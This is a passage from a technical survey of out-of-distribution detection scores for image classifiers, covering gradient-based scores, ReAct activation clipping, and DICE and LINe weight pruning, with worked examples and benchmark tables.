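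Using more of the network made the score worse. The gradient of the first block gave an FPR95 of 73.52%, and the gradient of all parameters was almost 15 points worse than that of the last layer. This matters for whether gradients are useful, because the gradients of earlier layers don't reduce to U × V / K.

The choice of norm affects both factors. For any p-norm, the size of the gradient equals the p-norm of z times the p-norm of the differences p_k − 1/K. Under the L2 norm, the output factor is about 1 when all the probability is on one class and about 0.71 when it is split evenly between two. Under L1, the two values are almost equal. Switching to L2 therefore brings back the penalty for splitting probability between similar classes. It also gives more influence to the few largest activations. Still higher norms do worse, with FPR95 reaching 83.56% for the L∞ norm, which uses only the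 largest entry of the gradient. Huang and colleagues suggest that L1 works best because it uses all dimensions equally. However, the best norm varies with the OOD data. On Textures, the L0.8 norm had an FPR95 of 33.40%, against 61.42% for L1, but on iNaturalist it was 16 points worse than L1.

They also replaced the uniform target with the predicted class, as if the prediction were the correct label. The L1 norm of the gradient then becomes

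2 (1 − p_max) × U

where p_max is the largest probability. ID images tend to have a small 1 − p_max but a large U, so the two factors work against each other. With the uniform target they work together. Huang and colleagues reversed the sign of the predicted-class version, since its gradients were smaller for ID images, but its FPR95 on SUN was still 48 points higher than GradNorm's. On the small example it happens to work, giving −1.09 for A and −1.63 for B, because here the OOD input has the larger features.

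GradNorm performed worse on wider networks. Tripling the width raised FPR95 from 55.84% to 66.20% for a ResNetv2-101 and from 56.91% to 61.74% for the 50-layer version. Depth made little difference at standard width. Huang and colleagues suggest that too many parameters make the gradients of ID and OOD images harder to distinguish, but they did not test this explanation separately.

### Whether the gradients do the work

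Igoe and colleagues argue that GradNorm works because it combines the size of the features with the shape of the softmax output, and that gradients are only a roundabout way to do this. The derivation confirms this for the last-layer version, since multiplying U by V gives exactly the same score without backpropagation. Huang and colleagues had already published this factorization, but used it to explain why gradients are informative.

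If gradients have no special role, other ways of combining the features with the output should work too. Igoe and colleagues tried several on the same ResNetv2-101. The table gives average AUROC on the four-dataset suite:

| Output measure | Alone | Multiplied by U |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Total variation distance (GradNorm's V) | 81.6 | 86.4 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 87.9 |

U × energy beat GradNorm on all four datasets. Replacing the L1 norm of the features with the L0.3 norm raised the average to 91.7%, but Igoe and colleagues had searched 48 combinations on the test sets and acknowledge that the comparison is not exactly fair. Unlike GradNorm, U × energy has the drawback that adding the same constant to every bias can change the ranking, because energy depends on the overall level of the logits. On the small example, U × energy fails in the same way as GradNorm, with 24.57 for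 A and 36.85 for B.

Not every gradient score works well, either. Igoe and colleagues devised ExGrad, which averages the size of the gradient over the possible labels, weighting each label by its predicted probability. It also factors:

ExGrad = 2U × Σ_k p_k (1 − p_k)

On ImageNet its AUROC was only 69.4%. Igoe and colleagues were unsure why, but judging from the formula, it may be because the factors conflict, as they do with the predicted-class target. The sum is small for a confident prediction, while U tends to be large for an ID image.

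On small datasets, even the features were unnecessary. Igoe and colleagues tested networks trained on handwritten digits, house numbers or CIFAR-10, using the other two datasets as out-of-distribution data. GradNorm's V alone averaged an AUROC of 93.5%, higher than the full GradNorm (90.6%) and every gradient score they tried.

Igoe and colleagues also tested the idea behind Lee and AlRegib's method, which is that an unfamiliar image requires large changes to the layers that extract features. GradNorm's loss involves only one image, so it can be reduced by adjusting the network's output for that image without learning anything general. They therefore added one training image from each class to the loss, so that reducing it would require the network to keep classifying known images correctly. If feature extraction mattered, the gradient of all layers should then have outperformed that of the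 last layer. It averaged 78.7%, against 92.5% for the last layer, but most of that gap comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the all-layer version fell to chance. On the other four pairs of datasets, the two versions were within about three points of each other.

This evidence shows that GradNorm does not need gradients. It does not rule out that gradients contain useful information, and Igoe and colleagues leave that possibility open. A gradient score that goes beyond features and outputs would have to use earlier layers, and do so better than by adding up the size of all their gradients.

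### Later gradient scores

GradOrth addresses the failure on B by ignoring activation in unusual directions. Behpour and colleagues collect the features of ten ID images per class and use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization, to find the main directions in which those features lie. They keep enough directions to account for 97% of the features' total squared size. The score is the L2 norm of the last-layer gradient after projection onto these directions. The gradient is again an error vector e, the difference between the softmax output and the target, times the features. Projecting it changes only the features, so

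GradOrth = ‖e‖ × ‖Pz‖

where P is the projection and both norms are L2. This score doesn't need a backward pass either.

In the small example, the training features use only the first three coordinates, and the 97% rule keeps all three. Projection leaves A unchanged and turns B into (1, 1, 1, 0). With GradNorm's uniform target, e has a norm of 0.706 for both inputs. A scores 0.706 × 4.243 = 2.99 and B scores 0.706 × 1.732 = 1.22, so the two are ranked correctly.

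On a ResNet-50 and the four-dataset suite, GradOrth had an average FPR95 of 18.57%, less than half of GradNorm's 40.29%. Without the singular value decomposition, GradOrth's FPR95 rose to 32.69%, so much of the improvement comes from discarding minor directions. Using the gradients of all layers made GradOrth slightly worse, at 20.35%.

*GAIA* does use information from earlier layers. It takes derivatives with respect to the activations inside the network, which are also used to highlight the parts of an image that led to a prediction. One version, GAIA-Z, counts the nonzero derivatives of the predicted class's logit, because OOD images produced far fewer zeros in the paper's experiments. Another, GAIA-A, averages the derivatives within each channel and divides by a similar quantity from the last feature map. A and B cannot illustrate either version, because the example has no earlier layers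 and the derivative of the class 1 logit with respect to z is w1 = (1, 0, 0, 0.5) for both inputs.

On Google's ResNetv2-101, GAIA-A had an average FPR95 of 37.42%, against 54.70% for GradNorm and 32.18% for ASH, a method that prunes activations. GAIA-Z had an FPR95 of 11.32% on Textures but above 64% on the other three datasets. *GAIA* acknowledges poorer results on vision transformers. It also claims that, unlike GradNorm, it can process many images at once, but this assumes GradNorm is computed by backpropagation. With the formula U × V / K, GradNorm can also process a whole batch.

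*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) uses a gradient to decide which features to remove. It sets to zero the 5% of features to which the predicted class's logit is most sensitive, then computes energy from the corrected logits. When the method uses penultimate features, this gradient is again the classifier's weight vector for the predicted class. On a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, the method lowered FPR95 to 7.91%, from 26.55% with energy alone.

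GradPCA, from Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, uses the direction of the gradient instead of its size. It averages the gradients of the training images in each class and finds the main directions in which these averages vary. For a new image, it subtracts the overall average from the gradient and computes

GradPCA = ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖

where g is the result and P projects it onto those directions. The ratio is 1 when g lies entirely within them and 0 when g is perpendicular to them. An unusually long gradient thus gets no credit for its length.

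Seleznova and colleagues compared several of these scores on a network pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Average FPR95 over six OOD sets was 27.87% for GradPCA and 31.79% for GradOrth. GAIA-A, at 69.80%, did worse than the energy score, at 58.41%. The best result, 23.12%, came from a method that finds the main directions in the network's activations and uses no gradients.

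## ReAct: clipping large activations

GradNorm ranks the OOD input B above A because it counts B's large fourth activation as a sign of familiarity. ReAct, short for rectified activations, instead limits how much any single activation can contribute. It replaces each penultimate activation with the smaller of itself and a cap c, recomputes the logits, and takes the energy score:

z̄_i = min(z_i, c)

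ℓ̄ = Wz̄ + b

ReAct = log Σ_k exp(ℓ̄_k)

If c is higher than every activation, ReAct equals the ordinary energy score.

Sun and colleagues based ReAct on a pattern they noticed in the penultimate features of an ImageNet ResNet-50. On ID images, all the units had about the same average activation. On iNaturalist plant images, the averages varied much more from unit to unit, and some were far above the rest. A few such large activations can raise a logit, and therefore the energy, even if the image contains none of the classes the classifier was trained on.

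Because ReLU activations are never negative, clipping them at c also limits the logit of class k to at most b_k plus c times the sum of the positive weights in w_k. Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up an input eventually makes a ReLU network almost certain of one class, but their proof depends on logits that grow without limit, so it doesn't apply after clipping.

### Setting the cap

The cap c is a percentile of the activations on ID images, so at the 90th percentile, 90% of ID activations are below c. Sun and colleagues tried seven percentiles from 10 to 99, using images of Gaussian noise as a substitute for OOD images. The 90th percentile gave the best FPR95 and set c to 1.00 on their ResNet-50. This procedure works only if the network responds to noise much as it does to real OOD images. They checked that noise also produces uneven and unusually high activations.

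Clipping also changes some class predictions. At the 90th percentile, it reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy on ID images from 75.08% to 73.75%. Only the OOD score requires the clipped activations, so once the detector accepts an image, the classifier can avoid this loss by using the original activations to choose the class. The only extra computation is running the last layer a second time.

### A and B with different caps

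The cap determines whether ReAct separates the two example inputs:

| Cap c | Energy of A (ID) | Energy of B (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or higher | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| 5 | 4.09 | 3.65 |
| 4 | 4.09 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.24 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.29 |

With c = 4, A stays at (4, 1, 1, 0), while B becomes (1, 1, 1, 4). B's logit for class 1 falls from 4 to 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the ranking is correct. A lower cap also reduces A's first activation, which is the evidence for its class. For caps between 1 and 4, A's logit for class 1 is c and B's is 1 + c/2. The two are equal at c = 2, and B scores higher below that. The 90th percentile of the twelve training activations in the example is 4, which happens to be the best cap.

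ReAct works on B only because B's fourth activation is larger than the cap. Suppose the weight on the fourth feature were 1 instead of 0.5, and B were (1, 1, 1, 3). Its logits would still be (4, 1, 1), but a cap of 4 would leave it unchanged and the inputs would have the same score. An activation of 3 is ordinary for the first three features but unprecedented for the fourth, and ReAct applies the same cap to all of them. It also doesn't use the weights that connect each feature to the classes. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (Sun, 2023) describes how ReAct led to DICE, which uses activations and weights together and is the subject of the next section.

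### The results of 2021

ReAct greatly improved on the energy score when it appeared. These are the FPR95 results for a ResNet-50 on the four-dataset suite:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| ReAct | 20.38 | 24.20 | 33.85 | 47.30 | 31.43 | 92.95 |

ReAct's average FPR95 was 25 points lower than that of ODIN, the best earlier score in the comparison. The improvement was much smaller on Textures than on the other three datasets. On MobileNet-v2, a small network designed for phones, ReAct lowered average FPR95 from 62.39% to 45.02%.

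Clipping can also be combined with other logit-based scores, but it helped them less. On the same ResNet-50, it lowered average FPR95 from 56.48% to 44.10% for ODIN and from 66.95% to 58.28% for MSP. One likely reason is that these two scores, unlike energy, don't change when clipping lowers all of an OOD image's logits by the same amount.

Sun and colleagues also measured how the percentile affects the results:

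| Percentile | Cap c | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | ID accuracy with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | – | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39 | 92.39 | 74.76 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08 | 92.05 | 72.91 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

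Clipping only the top 1% of activations produced about half of the total improvement in FPR95, so the most extreme values cause much of the error that clipping corrects. Similarly, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that removing only the highest and lowest 0.1% of values on a ResNet-50 gave a large improvement over the energy score.

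As in the small example, setting the cap too low is worse than not clipping at all. Lowering c from 0.72 to 0.50 raised FPR95 by 33 points, to well above the level without clipping. On this network, every percentile from 80 to 99 beat plain energy, so the safe range is fairly wide.

Clipping the output of earlier layers gave worse results than no clipping. The average FPR95 was 84.83% when clipping after the first of ResNet-50's four blocks, 76.25% after the second and 63.87% after the third. Sun and colleagues point out that early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which ID and OOD images share.

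### Why clipping lowers OOD scores more

Clipping an activation z at a cap c reduces it by max(z − c, 0), so clipping lowers OOD activations more than in-distribution activations if the OOD activations exceed the cap by more on average. Sun and colleagues use a statistical model to show when this happens.

The ReAct paper models each activation on ID images as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values set to zero, as ReLU does. For OOD images, it assumes that each unit has its own typical activation level, which is moderate for most units and very high for a few. This assumption is based on measurements on all four OOD datasets. Pooling the units gives a distribution with a long upper tail, which the paper approximates by joining two halves of normal curves at a peak μ. The lower half has width (1 + ε)σ and the upper half has width (1 − ε)σ,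 so a negative ε means a longer upper tail and ε = 0 gives the ordinary normal distribution.

If the cap is above the peak, the average reduction is

(1 − ε)² σ [φ(t) − t(1 − Φ(t))], where t = (c − μ) / ((1 − ε)σ)

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, the formula gives:

| Spread σ | Skew ε | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|
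| 0.5 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.137 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.198 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.481 |

More skew and more spread each increase the reduction from clipping. In this model, clipping would therefore lower OOD activations more than ID activations even if the OOD activations were more variable but not skewed.

If clipping lowers every activation by r on average, the average logit of class k changes by −r times the sum of the weights in w_k, so it falls only if that sum is positive. Clipping a large activation that has a negative weight raises the logit.

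Adding a constant *a* to every weight can make the sums positive without changing the softmax probabilities, so Sun and colleagues treat positive sums as a harmless assumption. But this adjustment changes the energy score, because it raises every logit by *a* times the sum of the activations, which adds a multiple of the features' L1 norm to the score. They report that ReAct works without the adjustment and that detection improved with it.

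The theory also deals only with averages, and a larger gap between average scores does not guarantee better detection. Zhao and colleagues observe that multiplying all features by a large number widens this gap without making ID and OOD images easier to distinguish. Their own analysis gives better support for clipping. They calculated how strongly to weight activations of each size to separate ImageNet from iNaturalist on a ResNet-50, while limiting the overall size of the weights, and the resulting curve resembled ReAct's.

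### Batch normalization as a cause

The theory takes the high OOD activations as given. Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalization helps to cause them. A batch normalization layer rescales each unit using a mean and variance recorded on the training data:

BatchNorm(z) = γ (z − mean_ID) / √(variance_ID + δ) + β

γ and β are learned numbers, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On ID images, this keeps every unit in its usual range. OOD images can have different means and variances, so the same rescaling may leave some units much too high.

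To test this, they processed OOD images with means and variances computed from a batch of those images. The penultimate units then had nearly the same average activation, as they do for ID images. The energy score's AUROC, averaged over the four datasets, rose from 86.17% to 97.11%, compared with 92.95% for ReAct.

This supports the idea that mismatched statistics contribute to the high activations. The method can't be used as a detector because it requires a batch of images already known to be OOD, and Sun and colleagues present it as an upper bound on ReAct's performance. However, the experiment normalizes ID and OOD images differently, which may account for some of the separation.

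Networks without batch normalization show that it can't be the only cause. Group normalization computes its means and variances from each image separately, and weight normalization rescales the weights instead of the activations. Neither uses statistics recorded on the training data, but networks with these methods also had more irregular activations on OOD images. Clipping helped both:

| Network | Average FPR95, energy | Average FPR95, ReAct | Average AUROC, energy | Average AUROC, ReAct |
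|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalization | 66.28 | 51.58 | 85.38 | 87.48 |
| Weight normalization | 50.34 | 26.80 | 87.62 | 93.76 |

The benefit varied with the normalization method. On Textures, clipping lowered FPR95 from 61.65% to 13.74% with weight normalization, but only from 69.17% to 62.50% with group normalization, where AUROC also fell slightly. Sun and colleagues suggest that training adapts any network to ID data, so it behaves abnormally on other data, but they leave open what causes the skew.

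### When large activations are not a sign of OOD images

Clipping assumes that large activations are more typical of OOD images than of ID images. Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, derive this condition without assuming normal distributions. They look for the function g that best widens the gap between average ID and OOD activations while changing ID activations as little as possible. The solution is

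g(z) = z + λ(1 − p_OOD(z) / p_ID(z))

where p_OOD and p_ID are the densities of activation values on OOD and ID images, and λ sets the strength of the change. The function lowers values that are more common on OOD images and raises values that are more common on ID images. Lowering large activations is therefore right only if they are relatively more common on OOD images. If they mostly represent strong evidence for a known class, clipping removes useful information. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues found that high values should indeed be lowered, but so should very low ones, which ReAct leaves alone. The later section on ASH and SCALE covers methods that also change smaller activations.

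Results on other networks suggest that the assumption often holds only partly. Xu and colleagues report that on the ResNetv2-101 used to test GradNorm, ReAct lowered average FPR95 only from 71.03% to 67.30%, still well behind GradNorm. Nearly all of this improvement came from iNaturalist. FPR95 on the other three datasets changed by at most 0.1 points, and AUROC on Textures fell from 75.79% to 70.53%.

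Zhao and colleagues compared energy and ReAct on eight ImageNet classifiers, averaging the results over eight OOD datasets. MLP-Mixer divides an image into patches, as the transformers ViT and Swin do, but combines information from the patches using fully connected layers.

| Classifier | FPR95, energy | FPR95, ReAct | AUROC, energy | AUROC, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.97 | 42.29 | 81.01 | 86.54 |
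| MobileNet-v2 | 61.40 | 54.19 | 82.83 | 85.37 |
| ViT-B | 73.96 | 73.82 | 67.65 | 76.86 |
| ViT-L | 74.89 | 76.16 | 70.11 | 81.07 |
| Swin-S | 66.56 | 58.07 | 75.95 | 85.10 |
| Swin-B | 79.53 | 70.23 | 60.14 | 80.10 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 87.86 | 90.13 | 78.42 | 77.18 |
| MLP-Mixer-L | 84.60 | 89.03 | 79.01 | 78.32 |

Clipping made both measures worse on the two Mixers. On the two ViTs, it raised AUROC by about ten points but hardly changed FPR95. Much of the improvement on transformers makes up for poor results before clipping. On ViT-B, ReAct did worse on both measures than plain MSP, which had an FPR95 of 69.84% and an AUROC of 77.40%.

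ReAct's assumption that activations are never negative fails on Transformers and Mixers, which don't apply a ReLU just before the last layer and so can have strongly negative features. An upper cap leaves those values unchanged, even though a negative activation with a negative weight raises a logit just as a positive activation with a positive weight does. *CORE* (2026) reports that ASH similarly depends on the sparse activations of ReLU networks and falls almost to chance on an ImageNet ViT.

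ReAct also gives mixed results on ReLU networks for small images. With a ResNet-18, Sun and colleagues lowered average FPR95 from 71.93% to 59.61% on CIFAR-100, but only from 35.60% to 32.91% on CIFAR-10. Two later papers report very different results for a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues found almost no change, from 26.55% to 26.45%, while Zhao and colleagues found that FPR95 rose from 31.72% to 82.00%. Zhao and colleagues used the same six OOD datasets plus two more, but two extra datasets could not have raised an average of 26.45% above 45%. The rest of the difference must come from the cap or the trained network, and the percentile table shows how much a cap that is too low can hurt detection.

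Where the clipping happens could also matter. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, clipped at the 90th percentile before the last max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest activation in each small region. This affects more than 10% of the values the layer passes on, so it is harsher than clipping the penultimate features at the same percentile. They tested nine scores on VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. On average, clipping made all nine scores worse on both architectures. GradNorm, which multiplies by the sum of the activations, worsened most. On VGG-13, the average harm was almost six times as large on TinyImageNet as on the CIFAR datasets.

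## DICE: keeping only the weights that matter for training data

Input B gets a high energy because of a single weight, the 0.5 that connects the fourth feature to class 1. ReAct limits the activation that this weight multiplies, whereas DICE (directed sparsification; Sun and Li, 2021) removes the weight. Sun and Li observed that a class's logit depends mainly on a few features when the image is ID, while OOD images also activate many features that normally contribute little. DICE keeps the last-layer weights that contribute most on training images, sets the others to zero and computes the energy score from the new logits.

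### The contribution matrix

A weight's contribution to a logit is the weight times the activation it multiplies. DICE averages this over the training images:

V_ki = average of W_ki z_i

The mask M then marks the n largest entries of the whole matrix V:

M_ki = 1 if V_ki is among the n largest, otherwise 0

ℓ̂ = (M ⊙ W)z + b

DICE = log Σ_k exp(ℓ̂_k)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. With m features and K classes, the sparsity parameter is the share of weights that DICE drops:

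p = 1 − n/(mK)

DICE equals the energy score at p = 0. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K has 2,048 × 1,000 last-layer weights, so p = 0.7 keeps about 614,000 of them, or 614 per class on average.

The average covers all training images, whatever their class. Since W_ki is constant, V_ki is W_ki times the mean activation of feature i, so one pass over the training set is enough to build the mask. After a ReLU this mean can't be negative, so a negative weight never has a positive contribution. DICE therefore first removes the weights that lower a class's logit the most on average.

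As with ReAct, the classifier can still choose the class with its original last layer, so DICE need not cost any ID accuracy.

### A and B

The mean of the three training features is (2, 2, 2, 0), which gives these contributions:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Class 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

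Keeping the three largest of the twelve (p = 0.75) removes the 0.5 weight. A's logits stay at (4, 1, 1), with an energy of 4.09. B's logits fall to (1, 1, 1), with an energy of 2.10, so DICE ranks the two correctly.

DICE also works on the variant of B that ReAct missed, in which the fourth activation is only 3 and its weight is 1. DICE removes this weight whatever the size of the activation, because the fourth feature was inactive in training. If the feature had often been active in training, DICE might have kept the weight, and only ReAct would have reduced an unusually large activation.

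### The variance argument

Sun and Li explain DICE by its effect on the spread of OOD scores. Let v_i be the contribution of feature i to one class's logit on OOD images, with variance σ_i². If the contributions are independent, the variance of the logit is the sum of all the σ_i². Dropping features 1 to t therefore reduces it by

σ_1² + … + σ_t²

Suppose OOD inputs resemble B, but their fourth activation is 0 half of the time and 6 the other half. This activation then adds either 0 or 3 to the logit of class 1, and that contribution has a variance of 2.25. Removing the weight removes this variance. If ID scores stay high, this helps detection, because with a narrower spread, fewer OOD images score high enough to pass the threshold.

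Contributions in a real network are not fully independent. If two contributions always cancel each other, dropping one of them increases the variance. Sun and Li therefore also derive the reduction with covariances included:

Σ_{i≤t} σ_i² + 2 Σ_{all pairs} Cov(v_i, v_j) − 2 Σ_{kept pairs} Cov(v_i, v_j)

The DICE paper reports this reduction for images of house numbers on a CIFAR-10 network. The first two terms added up to 6.8 and the last was 2.2, so the net reduction was 4.6. Most of the covariances were close to zero.

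Pruning must preserve the average gap between ID and OOD images as well as lower the variance, since dropping every weight would remove all the variance but also all the information. On CIFAR-100, the measured gap between their average maximum logits was 6.67 without pruning and between 7.28 and 8.04 for p from 0.1 to 0.9. The variance argument doesn't predict this increase.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

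Sun and Li first tested DICE on DenseNet-101 networks with six OOD datasets:

| Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 26.55 | 68.45 | 94.57 | 81.19 |
| ODIN | 24.57 | 58.14 | 93.71 | 84.49 |
| ReAct | 26.45 | 62.27 | 94.95 | 84.47 |
| DICE | 20.83 | 49.72 | 95.24 | 87.23 |

Despite the better average, DICE raised the CIFAR-10 network's FPR95 on scenes from the Places database from 39.40% to 48.59%. DICE also combines less well with MSP than with the energy score, lowering MSP's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 only from 48.73% to 43.67%.

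On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and the four-dataset suite, DICE improved greatly on energy's average FPR95 of 58.41% but did not match ReAct:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 20.38 | 24.20 | 33.85 | 47.30 | 31.43 | 92.95 |
| DICE | 25.63 | 35.15 | 46.49 | 31.72 | 34.75 | 90.77 |
| DICE + ReAct | 18.64 | 25.45 | 36.86 | 28.07 | 27.25 | 93.40 |

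DICE beat ReAct only on Textures. Combining the two methods improved on ReAct alone by an average of 4.18 points, although Sun and Li's text gives 5.78. That improvement also came from Textures, because losses on SUN and Places outweighed a small gain on iNaturalist.

### How many weights to drop

Sun and Li chose p with images of Gaussian noise in place of OOD images, which gave 0.7 for ImageNet and 0.9 for both CIFAR datasets. The exact value matters little over a wide range:

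| Sparsity p | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC | ID accuracy with the mask | CIFAR-10 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.20 | 26.55 |
| 0.1 | 40.25 | 89.44 | 73.38 | 21.92 |
| 0.3 | 34.70 | 90.69 | 73.57 | 21.75 |
| 0.5 | 34.58 | 90.80 | 73.80 | 21.76 |
| 0.7 | 34.75 | 90.77 | 73.82 | 21.76 |
| 0.9 | 40.10 | 89.09 | 73.36 | 21.76 |
| 0.99 | 75.79 | 66.07 | 63.28 | 57.57 |

Dropping the lowest 10% of weights produced about three quarters of the best improvement on ImageNet. These weights have the most negative contributions, so much of the benefit comes from removing strong evidence against classes rather than weights that do nothing. Dropping them also causes nearly all the loss of accuracy up to p = 0.9, which suggests that this evidence helps the classifier tell known classes apart. Sun and Li found that the most negative contributions vary a lot on OOD images, while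 those in the middle of the ranking are small and steady on both in-distribution and OOD images.

### Why the choice of weights matters

Other ways of pruning the same share of the layer did much worse. These are the averages for the ImageNet ResNet-50 at p = 0.7:

| Dropped from the last layer | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (energy) | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| Random weights | 76.28 | 76.55 |
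| Random features | 83.91 | 64.98 |
| Weights closest to zero | 52.81 | 87.08 |
| Features with the smallest weights overall | 90.80 | 49.15 |
| Weights with the lowest contributions (DICE) | 34.75 | 90.77 |

Random pruning was worse than no pruning, even though it also reduces variance under the independence assumption. Pruning by magnitude helped a little, but it keeps large negative weights. It also ignores the activations, so it would keep a large weight on a feature that is inactive in training.

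An experiment on CIFAR-100 supports the explanation about negative contributions. Keeping the highest contributions gave an FPR95 of 49.72%, compared with 59.93% for a mixture of the highest and lowest, and 99.70% for only the lowest.

### Combining DICE with ReAct

The combination clips the activations, multiplies them by the masked weights and computes the energy. Clipping has to come first because the last layer sums all the contributions, and capping the resulting logit would also limit strong evidence spread over many ordinary activations.

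The order also matters when building the mask, because clipping changes the average activations. Suppose two features have equal positive weights. One has an activation of 0.3 on every training image, and the other has 50 on 1% of images and 0 on the rest. Their means are 0.3 and 0.5, so the second ranks higher. With a cap of 1, the second feature's mean drops to 0.01 and the ranking reverses. A mask built from unclipped activations can therefore keep weights that contribute almost nothing after clipping. But once the mask and cap are fixed, masking the weights before or after clipping the activations gives the same result.

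In the small example, the choice of cap matters less with the DICE mask. With a cap of 2, ReAct alone gives A and B the same energy, 2.55. Adding the mask lowers B to 2.10 and leaves A unchanged. With a cap of 1, both score 2.10, because clipping has removed the evidence for A's class and a mask can't restore it.

The best sparsity for DICE alone may also be wrong when DICE is combined with ReAct. In *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) tried the combination with three pruning levels and three activation caps on an ImageNet MobileNet-v2. The best pair used a cap of 1.0 and dropped only 10% of the weights, compared with the 70% recommended for DICE alone. Clipping may already have removed much of what heavier pruning would remove. Average FPR95 was 31.64%, against 41.92% for DICE and 45.02% for ReAct, though the combination's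 figure is probably somewhat optimistic because it is the best of nine settings. Djurisic and colleagues also object that the combination doubles the work of tuning. Their own method, ASH, prunes activations separately for each input.

Adding ReAct to DICE does not consistently help on small images. *LINe* (Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023) reports that, on a DenseNet, it lowered FPR95 from 20.83% to 16.48% on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it hardly changed FPR95 and lowered AUROC from 87.23% to 85.08%.

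### LINe: importance within each class

Because DICE averages over all classes, it can undervalue a feature that matters to only one of them. If a feature has an activation of 5 on one class in 1,000 and 0 elsewhere, its mean is only 0.005 when the classes are equally common. LINe, short for leveraging important neurons, measures importance within each class instead. For an image of class l, the importance of feature i is

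s_i = |z_i × ∂f/∂z_i|

where f is the network's output. This approximates how much the output would change if z_i were zero, and Ahn and colleagues use it as an estimate of the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of each player's share in a joint result. If f is the logit of class l, the derivative is just the weight W_li, so the importance is again weight times activation, now without its sign.

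LINe averages these values over the training images of each class. For a new image, it clips the activations, keeps the features that matter most for the predicted class, masks the weights similarly and computes the energy. The classifier predicts class 1 for both A and B, and only the first feature matters for that class. Keeping only that feature and capping it at 4 gives an energy of 4.04 for A and 1.55 for B.

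On the ImageNet ResNet-50, LINe had an average FPR95 of 20.70%, compared with 27.25% for DICE with ReAct. Without the step that drops features, it had 23.19%, so most of the improvement came from choosing weights by class. However, the result depends on the pruning levels. Ahn and colleagues tried 25 pairs of levels on the OOD test sets, and the second-best had an FPR95 of 24.36%. The best pair dropped 10% of features and 10% of weights on ImageNet, but 90% of each on CIFAR-10.

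### When DICE removes too little or too much

DICE can't help with an OOD input that activates the features the known classes rely on. In the small example, the features (4, 4, 4, 0) give an energy of 5.10, well above A's 4.09. The mask keeps all three weights involved, so DICE leaves the score unchanged. An image of an unknown animal with familiar fur, eyes and ears could cause the same problem.

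Dropping too many weights removes the evidence for known classes. If DICE keeps only two weights in the example and drops class 1's, A and B both get the logits (0, 1, 1) and the same score, 1.86.

Useful weights can also disappear at moderate sparsity if activations can be negative. Suppose a feature is 3 on half of the training images and −3 on the other half, with a weight of 2. It changes the logit by 6 in one direction or the other on every image, but its average contribution is zero, so DICE is likely to drop it. This may be why DICE is unreliable on transformers, whose final features take both signs. Zhao and colleagues tested it on the same eight ImageNet classifiers and OOD datasets as ReAct:

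| Classifier | FPR95, energy | FPR95, DICE | AUROC, energy | AUROC, DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.97 | 45.32 | 81.01 | 83.64 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 61.40 | 49.33 | 82.83 | 84.63 |
| ViT-B | 73.96 | 89.68 | 67.65 | 71.32 |
| ViT-L | 74.89 | 72.38 | 70.11 | 67.08 |
| Swin-S | 66.56 | 78.84 | 75.95 | 49.06 |
| Swin-B | 79.53 | 77.89 | 60.14 | 50.10 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 87.86 | 57.12 | 78.42 | 80.60 |
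| MLP-Mixer-L | 84.60 | 61.98 | 79.01 | 80.75 |

DICE reduced AUROC to about chance on both Swin networks, and from 88.82% to 42.05% on a ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Negative activations can't fully explain these failures, because the Mixers have them too, and DICE lowered the Mixers' FPR95 by more than 20 points while ReAct raised it. Training matters as well as architecture, since Krumpl and colleagues found that some modern training recipes make a ResNet-50's features sparser.

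## ASH and SCALE: pruning and rescaling activations

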